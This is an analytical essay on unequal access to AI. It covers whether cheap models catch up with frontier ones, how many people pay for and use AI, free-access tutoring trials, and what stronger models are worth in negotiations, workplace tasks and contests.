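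A "meek" developer always spends $1,000 on training, while a rich one increases its spending by a factor of about 3.6 a year. Each year, better chips give both developers 1.4 times as much computing per dollar, and better methods make each unit of computing 2.8 times as effective. With these values, the avoidable error changes as follows.

| Year | Fixed budget | Growing budget | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
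| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 65 | 44 | 21 |
| 3 | 53 | 29 | 24 |
| 5 | 35 | 13 | 22 |
| 10 | 12 | 2 | 10 |

The gap peaks after a little more than three years and then shrinks, although the rich developer keeps increasing its budget. The rich developer's model has little error left to remove, while the meek developer still gains a lot from better chips and methods.

The meek model's lag in time keeps growing. In year five, it is as good as the leader was about 2.4 years earlier, and in year ten it is 4.8 years behind. On these assumptions, a long lag would be harmless because the later improvements are so small.

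People who only run models catch up faster. The paper assumes that a fixed budget per token pays for a model nine times larger every year. In its formula, such a model takes 81 times as much computation to train, while the leader's effective computation grows only about 14-fold a year. These users soon reach the leader's level and then can't go beyond it.

The argument assumes that better methods reach everyone, that developers train their models mainly to imitate human text, and that a small difference in loss means a small difference in usefulness. Developers keep many of these methods secret, and the authors themselves doubt that the other two assumptions hold everywhere. Developers now also train models by trial and error on tasks, which can teach skills that human text does not contain, and in a contest a tiny advantage can decide who wins.

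Long tasks also magnify small differences in reliability. If a task has 50 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time succeeds in 61 percent of attempts, while a model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time succeeds in 8 percent. The paper includes a version of this effect and finds that the leaders' advantage lasts longer when tasks have more steps.

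Some later evidence supports the paper. Its data showed a shrinking gap between the best models and cheap ones on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and the price of a given level of ability has kept falling since. Its assumption about how fast the leaders' training compute grows has also held up. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts that growth at five times a year, the rate the paper used before subtracting hardware improvements.

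But the leaders' advantage has not visibly disappeared on the newest work. Time horizons are lengthening faster than they used to, which is hard to reconcile with ever smaller gains in usefulness. Open-weight models still trail by months, and that lag understates the gap for developers with little compute, because open-weight models can themselves be very large. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Gundlach and colleagues also find that frontier models have become more expensive to run. This weakens the version of the theory about users, which treats the price per token as the obstacle and leaves out that newer models use more tokens per answer.

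The AI newsletter Interconnects describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. A fixed task, such as summarising a contract, soon becomes cheap for everyone, but a firm competing on the hardest tasks faces a new gap with each release. *Meek Models* acknowledges that small groups could build up power before the cheap models arrive.

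## Who uses the best models and how much price explains

Waiting several months for a better model matters only to people who would have used it. Most people of working age don't use AI, although several companies offer it free. People differ in whether they have access to AI, whether they use it, and how deeply they use it. Deep use here means choosing the strongest models, handing work to agents and giving them long tasks.

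The available figures measure different aspects of AI access and use. Counts of paying customers mostly measure access. Microsoft estimates how many people use any AI product. Anthropic publishes how much people in each country use Claude, which combines the number of users with how much each one uses it. It also publishes some figures on depth of use, such as which models people use and how many tokens a conversation takes.

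### How many people pay

In early December 2026, OpenAI said ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying subscribers and about 1.2 billion weekly users, or roughly one subscriber for every twelve weekly users (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). In February, it had reported more than 50 million subscribers and more than 900 million weekly users, or about one for every eighteen.

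The number of payers grew by about 70 percent from February to December, rather than doubling, if business users are counted in both months. Kowalski (2026) points out in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paid Plans* that the February figure covered only consumers, while the December figure includes business plans. Search Engine Land reported that OpenAI also had more than 9 million paying business users in February. Adding them brings the February total to about 59 million, or one in fifteen weekly users.

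These figures are rough. OpenAI has not said how the 100 million divides between individuals and businesses, or whether it includes education accounts. Someone with a private subscription and an account at work may be counted twice, and an employee who never opens the work account may be counted as a paying user.

Paying also doesn't guarantee a better model, since ChatGPT's $8 Go plan offers the same model as the free plan. According to Muppidi's *OpenAI Sees $8 ChatGPT Driving Consumer Subscribers to 122 Million This Year*, OpenAI expected this plan to raise the number of consumer subscribers to 122 million in 2026. If 40 million of the 100 million paying users were on Go, for example, only the other 60 million, or 5 percent of weekly users, would be paying for a stronger model.

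The forecast suggests that price affects who subscribes, since OpenAI expected the cheaper plan to attract new customers. But someone who moves from the free plan to Go gets more usage, not a better model, so the number of subscribers can rise without narrowing the gap in model quality.

### Use by country

Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product, such as a chatbot, during a given period. It scales up anonymous records of activity on its own products to the whole population, adjusting for each country's mix of devices and how many people are online. The table compares the Global North and the Global South, roughly the richer and poorer countries. Figures up to early 2026 come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), and second-quarter figures come from 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese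 news report on the next edition.

| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The latest figure for AI use worldwide is 18.8 percent. Microsoft describes the gap between North and South as widening, which is true in percentage points, but the ratio has hardly changed. Use grew by about 5 percent in each group between the first and second quarters of 2026, and when both groups grow at the same rate, the gap in points widens while the ratio stays the same.

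The levels of use are uncertain. Microsoft's estimate implies that about a billion working-age people used AI in the second quarter, yet ChatGPT alone had 1.2 billion weekly users by December. Growth since June, users outside the age range and people with several accounts may explain the difference. Microsoft estimates that 33 percent of working-age people in the United States use AI, while Axios reported in July that nearly half of American adults use chatbots. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) says that Microsoft's coverage is limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China. This casts some doubt on Microsoft's finding that Russia and Iran are among the fifteen countries where use has grown fastest.

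Subscription prices can't explain much of the difference between North and South in this table, because Microsoft also counts people who use only free products. The richer countries also don't rank in order of income. In the first quarter of 2026, 31.3 percent of working-age Americans used AI, compared with 47.8 percent in France, 44.2 percent in Spain and 31.0 percent in Poland, although average incomes are higher in the United States than in the other three countries.

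Across the full range of countries, AI use rises with income. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper behind Microsoft's figures, found a strong correlation between AI use and GDP across 147 economies. Anthropic found that a country with 1 percent higher GDP per person had 0.7 percent more Claude use per working-age person. If this relationship held everywhere, a country twice as rich would use Claude about 1.6 times as much per working-age person, and one ten times as rich about five times as much.

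But it may not hold everywhere. In January, Anthropic (2026) said that GDP per person explains uneven adoption around the world well. Strauss (2026), in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, used Anthropic's data to argue that this is untrue of middle-income countries, where much of the world's population lives. That counts against the view that the price of a plan is the main obstacle. If it were, adoption should rise visibly with income even among these countries, because a $20 plan takes three times as large a share of a $500 monthly income as of a $1,500 one.

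Claude use has become slightly more concentrated among countries and slightly less concentrated among American states. In its March report, Anthropic (2026) added up every country's use per person and found that the top 20 countries accounted for 48 percent of the total, up from 45 percent. Over the same period, the share of the ten states with the highest use fell from 40 to 38 percent. According to Anthropic, India accounts for 5.8 percent of total use, second only to the United States, but this is a small share for a country with more than a sixth of the world's people.

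All of Anthropic's figures cover only its own customers. Someone who uses only ChatGPT does not appear in them, and if many people in a country switched from Claude to a competitor, AI use there would seem to fall.

### How deeply people use it

In spring 2026, Opus was the strongest Claude model on general sale. It handled 54 percent of sessions in the programming tool Claude Code but only 10 percent of conversations in the chat window and in Cowork, an agent for other kinds of work, according to the June Economic Index report from Anthropic (2026). Price may be part of the reason, since Anthropic reserves Opus for paying subscribers. Programmers also have more reason to choose a strong model than people who want a recipe.

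Even people who use the same model differ in how much they delegate to it. Anthropic rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. Among conversations served by the cheaper model Sonnet, it rated autonomy 0.26 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork. To get a blog post, a typical user of chat or Cowork went through 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while a typical user of Claude Code gave a single instruction. Much of this difference therefore seems to depend on which product people use and how they have learned to work with it.

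Anthropic also sorted work conversations by the occupation whose workers usually do the task. Conversations in the best-paid third of occupations used 2.07 times as many tokens as those in the worst-paid third, almost entirely because they had 1.53 times as many turns and 1.34 times as much output per turn. About 44 percent of the relationship between wages and tokens reflects what people asked for, because better-paid work more often involves things like apps, which take more than three times the median number of tokens. A typical explanation takes about a fifth of the median.

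Anthropic classified the task and did not know the user's income, so this pattern does not show that rich people use AI more deeply. A student's request for a marketing plan counts as marketing work. The pattern also has large exceptions. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, yet conversations about pharmacists' tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens.

Anthropic's users differ greatly from the overall workforce. The company linked survey answers from about 9,700 regular users to their activity. Roughly 30 percent worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4 percent of American employees, and 23 percent were managers, compared with 7 percent. Anthropic says the survey does not represent the general population, since it invited only Claude users and left out infrequent ones. Americans in general most often use chatbots to look up information, according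 to Axios, and free plans can already do that.

### What happens when AI is free

OpenAI's researchers pay nothing themselves for the company's models, yet a researcher at the 90th percentile uses them more than ten times as much as the median researcher. If price were the main obstacle to using AI, people who get it free should use it much more, and about equally. The researchers' jobs differ, and one who runs experiments may need more tokens than one who plans them, but none of the gap comes from a subscription price.

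Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, ran a more careful test, a randomised trial in 18 middle schools in Tennessee over two school years. In each school, they randomly chose one or two of the three grades. Students in those grades who were behind in mathematics practised on Khan Academy, a website with lessons and exercises, during daily remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes. At any point they could open the site's AI tutor, Khanmigo, with one click. Khanmigo gives hints and asks guiding questions but withholds the answer. The remaining grades kept their usual remedial lessons, some of which used other software without an AI tutor.

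The trial removed most of the usual barriers to use. The students paid nothing, the sessions were compulsory, a teacher was there to help, and the tutor suggested questions they could ask. The programme cost roughly $15 per student per year.

Records from the second year show that 96 percent of the students messaged Khanmigo at least once, but the median student sent it nothing on two-thirds of practice days. Even among sessions with a wrong answer, that student messaged it in only 17 percent. Most messages were answers of a word or two, or clicks on a suggested prompt. Only 14.5 percent contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

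Nearly all of these students would count as AI users under a measure like Microsoft's, which includes anyone who used AI during the period. The trial shows that such a measure can capture little about depth of use, and that a free tool can reach almost everyone and still get little use.

The students' mathematics scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. Sal Khan, Khan Academy's founder, prefers the higher estimate of 0.14 for a full year of active participation (*What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*). Both estimates are for the whole programme, which includes at least half an hour of extra practice a week. Oreopoulos and Low found the gains similar to those from Khan Academy without AI, so the extra practice may account for all of them.

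In two other trials, elementary school children got an AI reading tutor. In *Access is Not Enough* (2026), nearly half of the children who were supposed to use the tutor on their own never did, even though the schools set time aside for it. The rest averaged only two to five minutes a week. When a person sat with the children to encourage them, weekly use rose by one to four minutes. Both school districts served many poor families, according to Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026), so a policy of free access would be meant to help children like these.

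These trials are good evidence that free access alone does not produce deep use among people who did not ask for it, but much weaker evidence about everyone else. The participants were children, those in Tennessee were struggling with the subject, and Khanmigo doesn't give students the answer, which is what many would most like from it. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology is ready for keen students who want a tutor, but that most students don't use it that way.

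Price and usage limits probably matter most to keen users. Most companies using Claude told Futurum in November that limits had recently slowed or blocked their work. Donner, a subscriber, expects he would use AI much less, and differently, without a subscription. A free top plan would presumably help a freelance programmer who runs out of tokens every afternoon do more, but not a child who ignores an AI tutor. A trial that gave free top plans to a random half of interested adults and compared how much agent work each half did would test the effect of price far better than a school programme.

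Free offers can even widen the gap in use. Oreopoulos and Low cite earlier research in which advantaged families were more likely to take up optional educational resources. People with more schooling and spare time may also be quicker to claim a free AI plan and find a good use for it.

### Other reasons for not using AI

Differences in internet access and basic digital skills explain much of the gap in AI use between North and South. Microsoft reports that 90.1 percent of people in the North are online, compared with 65.7 percent in the South. Among people who are online, about 31 percent in the North and 23 percent in the South use AI, and the ratio between the two rates falls from 1.79 to 1.30. Basic digital skills are also less common in the South, at 48.2 percent compared with 70.1 percent. Among people who have them, the rates would be about 39 and 32 percent, a ratio of 1.23.

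This calculation is crude. Microsoft already uses internet access to scale up its estimates, so part of the relationship is built in, and the figures for internet access and AI use may not cover the same ages. Money also affects who is online. Many people are offline because they can't afford a phone or mobile data, and cheaper AI subscriptions would not help them. Governments would have to deal with obstacles other than price. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* includes among them weak electricity supply, data, management and institutions, as well as connectivity and skills.

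Language also affects AI use. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* adjusted for GDP and internet access and still found lower use in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where the main languages offer little digital text for models to learn from.

Changes over time in Japan and South Korea support the same conclusion. On a broad test of knowledge, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored about 50 percent in Japanese and 70 percent in English. GPT-4o narrowed the difference to 9 points, and on a harder version of the test, GPT-5 scored slightly higher in Japanese than in English. From the first half of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026, the share of people using AI rose by 34 percent in Japan and 43 percent in South Korea. Neither country became much richer in that time, so rising incomes can't explain the increase.

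The models were also improving in other ways, and new national policies were taking effect in Japan. A comparison with an English-speaking country helps a little, because general improvements should raise use there too. From the second half of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026, use rose by 21 percent in South Korea (from 30.7 to 37.1 percent) but by only 11 percent in the United States. This fits the language explanation, though the comparison covers only two countries.

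Some people who are online and have a suitable model may not know what to ask it. According to Oreopoulos and Low, Khan Academy's leaders found that students often struggled to formulate the questions a tutor needs. Khan Academy has since redesigned its AI tutor, Khanmigo, to start without waiting for a question. Axios claims that most people don't know what to do with frontier AI even where it is free, but gives no supporting figures.

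Distrust of AI is common in the United States. Pew Research figures cited by Axios show that 63 percent of people there think AI is advancing too quickly and only 16 percent expect it to benefit society over the next 20 years. But use has climbed while trust has fallen, so distrust can't be stopping everyone who feels it. It may do more to limit deep use, since someone who will ask a chatbot for a recipe may not want to let an agent read their email.

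Employees often don't decide which AI models they can use. A manager may buy them a cheaper plan, or an administrator may leave the best model switched off. A survey that measures only use can't distinguish workers whose employers forbid AI from workers who aren't interested in it.

Others reasonably decide that AI has little to offer them. People who drive lorries, prepare food or work on building sites are under-represented both in Anthropic's survey and in Claude sessions. Some of them might benefit from AI if they tried it, but price is not necessarily the reason a bricklayer doesn't subscribe to Claude Max.

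### Income, jobs and price

Income tends to go with many of these other causes. Well-paid people are more likely to have good internet connections, long schooling and jobs that involve writing, analysis or programming. A correlation between income and use of the best models can therefore be misleading about how much price matters.

Suppose 60 percent of office workers and 10 percent of manual workers use AI, whatever they earn. In a rich group, 80 percent have office jobs, and in a poor group, 20 percent do; the rest have manual jobs. The share of AI users is then 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 10 = 50 percent in the rich group and 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 10 = 20 percent in the poor one. This gap comes from the difference in jobs and not from price, so a free plan would not narrow it, even though income seems to have a large effect.

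Real data rarely separate the effect of price cleanly from other causes. Within the United States, Anthropic found that states with more computing and mathematical professionals use Claude more. Their jobs may explain this, since Claude's plans cost the same in every state, but these professionals are also well paid and can more easily afford the plans. Comparing people who do the same work but have different incomes would get closer to the effect of price. Even then, income and use could be correlated because using AI helps some people earn more.

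Price more plausibly explains differences in how deeply people use AI than whether they use it at all. People can use AI on a free plan, but hundreds of hours of agent work a month cost far more than most people can pay. The figures here don't show how much of the gap in depth would disappear if that work were free, but the spread in use among OpenAI's researchers suggests that a good deal would remain.

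The effect of free subscriptions depends as much on how many people don't use AI as on why they don't. Of every 100 working-age people in the Global South, about 16 use AI. If one in twelve of those users pays, as with ChatGPT worldwide, one or two have a paid plan, and the true number is probably lower. Making paid plans free would offer about 15 of the 100 a better plan. The other 84 don't use the free version, and most of them would first need a connection, a model that works well in their language, or a reason to use it.

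## What a stronger model is worth to its user

People who already use AI benefit from a free subscription to a top plan only if the stronger model does something for them that the weaker one doesn't. The difference is hard to detect in some kinds of work, but in others it determines who gets the money.

### Absolute and relative gains

A stronger model can bring an absolute gain, which means better or faster work. For example, a tenant's AI might explain her medical results more clearly, which makes nobody else's explanation worse. A stronger model can also bring a relative gain, which comes from beating someone who has a weaker model. If the tenant's AI bargains her rent down by $50 a month, her landlord loses that $50.

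Suppose someone will sell a bicycle for $40 or more, and a buyer will pay up to $60. A sale at any price in between creates $20 of value, and the price determines how they split it. If equally good AI agents negotiate for them, they might settle on $50. If the seller then pays $1 for a better model and the price moves to $53, the buyer loses $3. If the buyer also pays $1 to upgrade, the price returns to $50 and each of them is $1 worse off than at the start. Neither wants to be the only one to go back to the old model, because that would save $1 but lose $3 on the price.

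Someone else's upgrade makes a person worse off only when the gain is relative. Many upgrades bring both absolute and relative gains. A better agent may find a buyer whom a weaker one would have missed, which creates the whole $20. An absolute gain can also become a relative one, as when a faster translator undercuts slower colleagues.

### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 experiment in which 69 Anthropic employees in San Francisco let Claude agents buy and sell belongings for them. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, their prices and their preferred bargaining style. The answers became the agent's instructions. Each agent had $100 to spend, and the agents posted offers, haggled and closed deals on the office messaging system without consulting the employees.

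Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once. In two of them, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Employees carried out the deals from only one of the all-Opus markets, where their agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. They answered a survey before learning how the markets differed.

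| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals closed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 points higher | 0.057 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect. At the usual 0.05 threshold, the first three differences are significant and the last two are not. The median item sold for $12, so the price effects are about a fifth of a typical price. In the most striking case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, and a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

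The two price effects nearly cancel. If a buyer and a seller both moved from Haiku to Opus, the estimates imply that the price would rise by $2.68 − $2.45 = 23 cents, as one would expect of a relative gain. The extra deals are harder to classify. Some may be trades that nobody would otherwise have made, but Opus and Haiku agents worked in the same markets, so an Opus agent may have closed others by reaching a buyer first.

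People with the weaker model did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they gave deals by Opus agents an average of 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked what they had bought and sold with Opus higher, and 11 ranked their Haiku result higher. With so few people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the difference to be statistically significant, so the survey can't rule out that people notice somewhat. But these participants could compare their results across all four markets, while a person in a real market sees only one and would probably find the difference harder to notice.

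Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on whether items sold or at what price, once Anthropic accounted for aggressive sellers' higher initial asking prices.

The participants were colleagues who had volunteered and were spending their employer's money, and at least one told Claude that it was important to seem nice. Strangers bargaining over rent may instruct their agents differently and check them more closely. The experiment also compared Anthropic's largest and smallest models, so it is weak evidence about differences between neighbouring tiers. Anthropic acknowledges that the price effects may be overestimated if Opus agents picked better opportunities. The company also sells both models and profits if customers believe that the expensive one is worth its price. Random assignment makes the result more credible, but a pilot this small needs to be repeated by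 researchers with no financial stake in the result.

### Other negotiations between unequal agents

An earlier simulation found a similar result. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over the prices of real electronics, vehicles and property. When a weak model sold to the strong model DeepSeek-R1, the price was on average 9.5 percent lower than when DeepSeek-R1 bargained with itself. When a weak model was the buyer, it paid about 2 percent more. The weak models were GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models from Alibaba, all far behind what free users get in late 2026, so the effects may differ in size today.

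A 2 percent loss gives a large buyer a far stronger reason to pay for a better model than it gives a small one. Someone who spends $500 a year on things with negotiable prices loses $10, while a company that buys $10 million of supplies loses $200,000.

When models come from different companies, strength is a less reliable guide to how they will fare in a negotiation. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports on 9,840 negotiations between a supplier and a buyer who knows more about demand for the product. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 sold to the weaker GPT-5-mini, the buyer got 35 percent of the joint profit. When the two swapped roles, the buyer got 52 percent. But Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max, kept 27 percent when it sold to the flagships of OpenAI and Google, while those two kept 43 and 48 percent as sellers.

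The agents' patience mattered more than their model, moving the buyer's share by about 40 percentage points, compared with 17 for swapping the two OpenAI models. This need not contradict Anthropic's finding that instructions had little effect, because patience in this game was a number that both sides knew and that determined how much they lost by delaying, while Anthropic's participants mostly asked for a tone of voice.

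Liang and Xu also found an absolute gain from stronger models. The weakest class of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of negotiations, the middle class in 0.6 percent and the flagships in none. A user who could afford only the middle tier would therefore have had almost all of the flagships' protection against bad contracts.

Results from other experiments differ on how much a model's strength matters and for whom. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found no consistent link between a model's size and how well it bargained, and all the models got worse terms when they bought from a monopolist. In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024), GPT-4 was clearly the best buyer, but all the models did about equally well as sellers. Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, found that the choice of model mattered more for sellers than for buyers.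 A stronger model probably does give its user an advantage in negotiation, but nobody can yet reliably estimate its size.

A person can also lose without facing a stronger agent. If customers with AI assistants avoid a company's hidden fees, the company may raise its basic price for everybody. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, simulated this in a car-rental market with 200 renters, half of whom had an assistant that could cancel an unwanted extra. While the rental companies' prices stayed fixed, the assistants saved their users $13.70 per rental day. Once the companies could respond, they raised their daily rates and the saving fell to $8.70.

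The renters without assistants paid $0.38 a day more, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −$0.60 to $1.30, so the simulation found no clear loss to them. A simpler calculation had predicted a loss of $3.60. The results differed partly because the companies also cut their fees, which helped everyone. However, language models played both the renters and the companies, and real companies may respond differently.

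### When workers get a stronger model

In most jobs, people use AI to do their own work rather than to bargain with someone else's agent. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) gave each of 300 professional translators one of 13 models or no AI. For every tenfold increase in the computing used to train the model, the translators worked 12.3 percent faster and earned 16.1 percent more per minute, and their grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations. The gains were four times as large for less skilled translators.

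In a second paper with the same main title, Merali (2025) repeated the experiment with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Access to any of the 13 models raised their basic earnings per minute by 81 percent. Using a model released a year later cut the time per task by only another 8 percent, or about two minutes on a 25-minute task. By this estimate, someone whose model is four months behind takes less than 3 percent longer, so having some AI matters far more than having the newest.

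The gain also varied with the type of task. Each year of progress cut the time spent on analysis and writing by 10.7 percent. On tasks with many steps and outside tools, such as making a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it, the reduction was 4.8 percent, which was not distinguishable from zero. But the participants had only a plain chatbot with few tools, so this result is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026.

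When the models worked alone, a tenfold increase in training compute raised their grades for quality by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and the best models averaged more than 6. People working with AI averaged about 4.3 whichever model they had, so those with the strongest models submitted worse work than the models would have produced alone. A stronger model may therefore be worth most to a user who is willing to leave its work unchanged, or to an employer who can use it in place of the user.

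People also need time to learn what a stronger model can do. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) asked 1,893 people to reproduce a picture with an image generator, randomly giving them either DALL-E 2 or the better DALL-E 3. Running the instructions written for DALL-E 2 through DALL-E 3 produced only about half of the improvement. The other half came from people at all skill levels changing their instructions as they saw how the new model responded. Comparing two tiers with the same request may therefore understate what the better one is worth.

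A company can also make a model stronger for its own staff. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) reports that Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro further on its internal code and engineering records, then ran a blind, randomised test on 29,000 users in September 2025. The group with the customised model needed 23 percent fewer rounds of conversation and submitted 11 to 14 percent more code changes made with the agent. Unlike the participants in Project Deal, these users worked with the model themselves. Those with the standard model complained that quality had dropped, and some looked for ways around the experiment.

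These are sizeable effects for a single step, and a small firm could not easily copy them, because Google used roughly a trillion tokens of training data. They cast doubt on the forecast, in the essay on outside access, that customisation would be the least important source of a gap. However, the test lasted only seven working days and measured how much code engineers kept, not profit.

When Claude Fable 5, one of the strongest models, was suspended for 19 days, most of its users switched to Opus 4.8, which scored 10.8 points lower on the programming test SWE-Bench Pro. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 of these users and compared them with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable. It measured the share of proposed code changes that went into a project within seven days. Access to Fable raised this share by an estimated 1.4 percentage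 points (95 percent confidence interval −1.4 to 4.3). After five other model upgrades, the share changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to 0.2).

Fable may still have been useful to them. Even before its release, nearly 93 percent of these developers' changes were merged within a week, so a better model had little room to improve the figure. In a sample of merged changes, the developers who wrote them had approved 95 percent, which shows only that they were satisfied. The measure also leaves out how long the work took. A separate count showed 2.4 percent more accepted changes per week after upgrades to other models. The interval ran from −4.9 to 10.2 percent, so a useful gain is still possible.

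Hua's explanation is that developers mostly hand over tasks that the older model can already do. When Fable returned, the same group named it in 27 percent of their changes, down from 82 percent before the suspension. The drop fits this explanation, although limits on Fable's use may have contributed.

### What the user brings

In Merali's study, less skilled translators gained most from better models, but AI advice had nearly the opposite effect on small businesses in Kenya. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), Otis, Clarke and colleagues randomly gave about half of 640 entrepreneurs a GPT-4 business adviser on WhatsApp. The others got business guides from the International Labour Organization, which almost nobody uses. Over the following months, the adviser had no detectable effect on average revenue and profit.

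The average combined different results for weaker and stronger businesses. In the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10 percent worse because of the adviser, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15 percent. Both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but the weaker owners were more likely to follow generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or advertising more, which can cost money without solving the problem. The stronger owners chose suggestions that suited their business, such as finding another source of power during blackouts.

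David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that people need some expertise to make good use of AI advice. All the entrepreneurs with an AI adviser used the same model, so the trial can't show whether a stronger model would have helped the weaker owners. It might have given them less generic advice, or the same advice in more convincing words.

*Verified, not generated* (2026) offers a way to reconcile such results. AI tends to narrow the gap between strong and weak users when it supplies expertise the weak users lack, or when its output is reliably good. In one study the paper reviews, inexperienced sales agents gained nearly six times as much from AI as experienced ones. AI tends to widen the gap when users have to decide for themselves what to accept. On this view, a better model helps weaker users most when it becomes reliable enough that they no longer need to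 judge its answers.

Sharp and colleagues doubt that this levelling will continue once agents run whole processes with little human input. The studies that found it gave employees a tool that helped them do better work. If an agent does the whole job, the gain may go to the owner of the business.

### Where a cheaper model is enough

A stronger model adds little to a task that the cheaper one already does well, or that neither can do. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), AI agents traded in markets where the price should come to reflect what each of them knows. In markets of medium difficulty, weaker models achieved this 69 percent of the time and frontier models every time. In the hardest markets, frontier models did no better than weaker ones. They were confidently wrong less often, but two-thirds of the time their prices carried no information.

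Extra computing time shows a similar pattern. In a side test in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six models counted letters with reasoning switched off and with it set to high. Overall accuracy rose from 80 percent with reasoning off to 99 percent with it on high. But in 18 of the 30 combinations of model and question, every answer was right in both settings, so the extra computing was wasted. In the other 12, accuracy rose from about 51 to 98 percent. Counting letters is a toy task, but a customer who pays for more reasoning on every request is probably also wasting money on requests the model would get right without it.

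A stronger model is worth more on longer tasks. In the earlier made-up example of a 50-step task, one model got each step right 99 percent of the time and the other 95 percent. Suppose the stronger model costs 48 cents per step and the weaker one 12 cents, the same ratio as the prices of GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. If one mistake ruins the task and the user has to start again, the average cost of a finished task is the cost of one attempt divided by the chance that an attempt succeeds.

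| Steps | Stronger model | Cheaper model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $5 | $2 |
| 30 | $19 | $17 |
| 50 | $40 | $78 |
| 100 | $131 | $2,027 |

The more expensive model is the cheaper choice for tasks of 34 steps or more. This threshold is higher if the user can repair mistakes along the way and lower if the user can't recognise them. The workplace experiments provide little evidence on this, because Merali's tasks took less than an hour and Hua's developers chose their own tasks.

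In a contest such as a tender, lawsuit or election campaign, slightly better work can be worth a lot more. Suppose two firms compete for a contract that would bring a profit of $1 million, and a better model raises one firm's chance of winning from 50 to 55 percent. On average, the upgrade earns that firm $50,000 and costs its rival the same amount. Even a $500 monthly plan is cheap by comparison, and the rival has just as much reason to buy it.

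Security is a contest too, because what a defender needs depends on what attackers have. Suppose a company's program has 20 flaws, and the company uses a model to find 16 of them and repairs those. An attacker with the same model would find only the repaired flaws, but an attacker with a model that finds those 16 and two more would have two ways in. The models would score 80 and 90 percent on a test, but that difference determines whether the attacker can break in.

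In security, however, people can benefit from other people's upgrades. Repairs to widely used software also protect people who could never afford the model that found the flaws, as long as they install them promptly.

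## Whether early users stay ahead

A firm that gets a stronger model before its rivals can profit while they wait. It has a lasting advantage only if it still does better after they get the same model.

Suppose two companies each spend $10 to process an order and charge the customer $11. The first gets a new model and cuts its cost to $8, so for a year it earns $3 per order while its rival earns $1. On 100,000 orders, that is an extra $200,000. Then the rival gets the model too. If its cost also falls to $8, competition may push the price down to $9, and both companies earn $1 again. The first company keeps its $200,000 but no longer has an advantage, and customers now get the whole $2 saving. If the first company has meanwhile learned to process an order for $7.50, it has a lasting advantage of 50 cents per order.

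### How a lead can last or fade

The extra 50 cents might come from practice. Staff who have used a model for a year know which jobs it does well and which mistakes to look for. But part of that knowledge goes out of date with every release. In the image experiment by Jahani and colleagues, people at all skill levels adjusted their instructions to the newer generator as they used it. A latecomer could presumably do the same.

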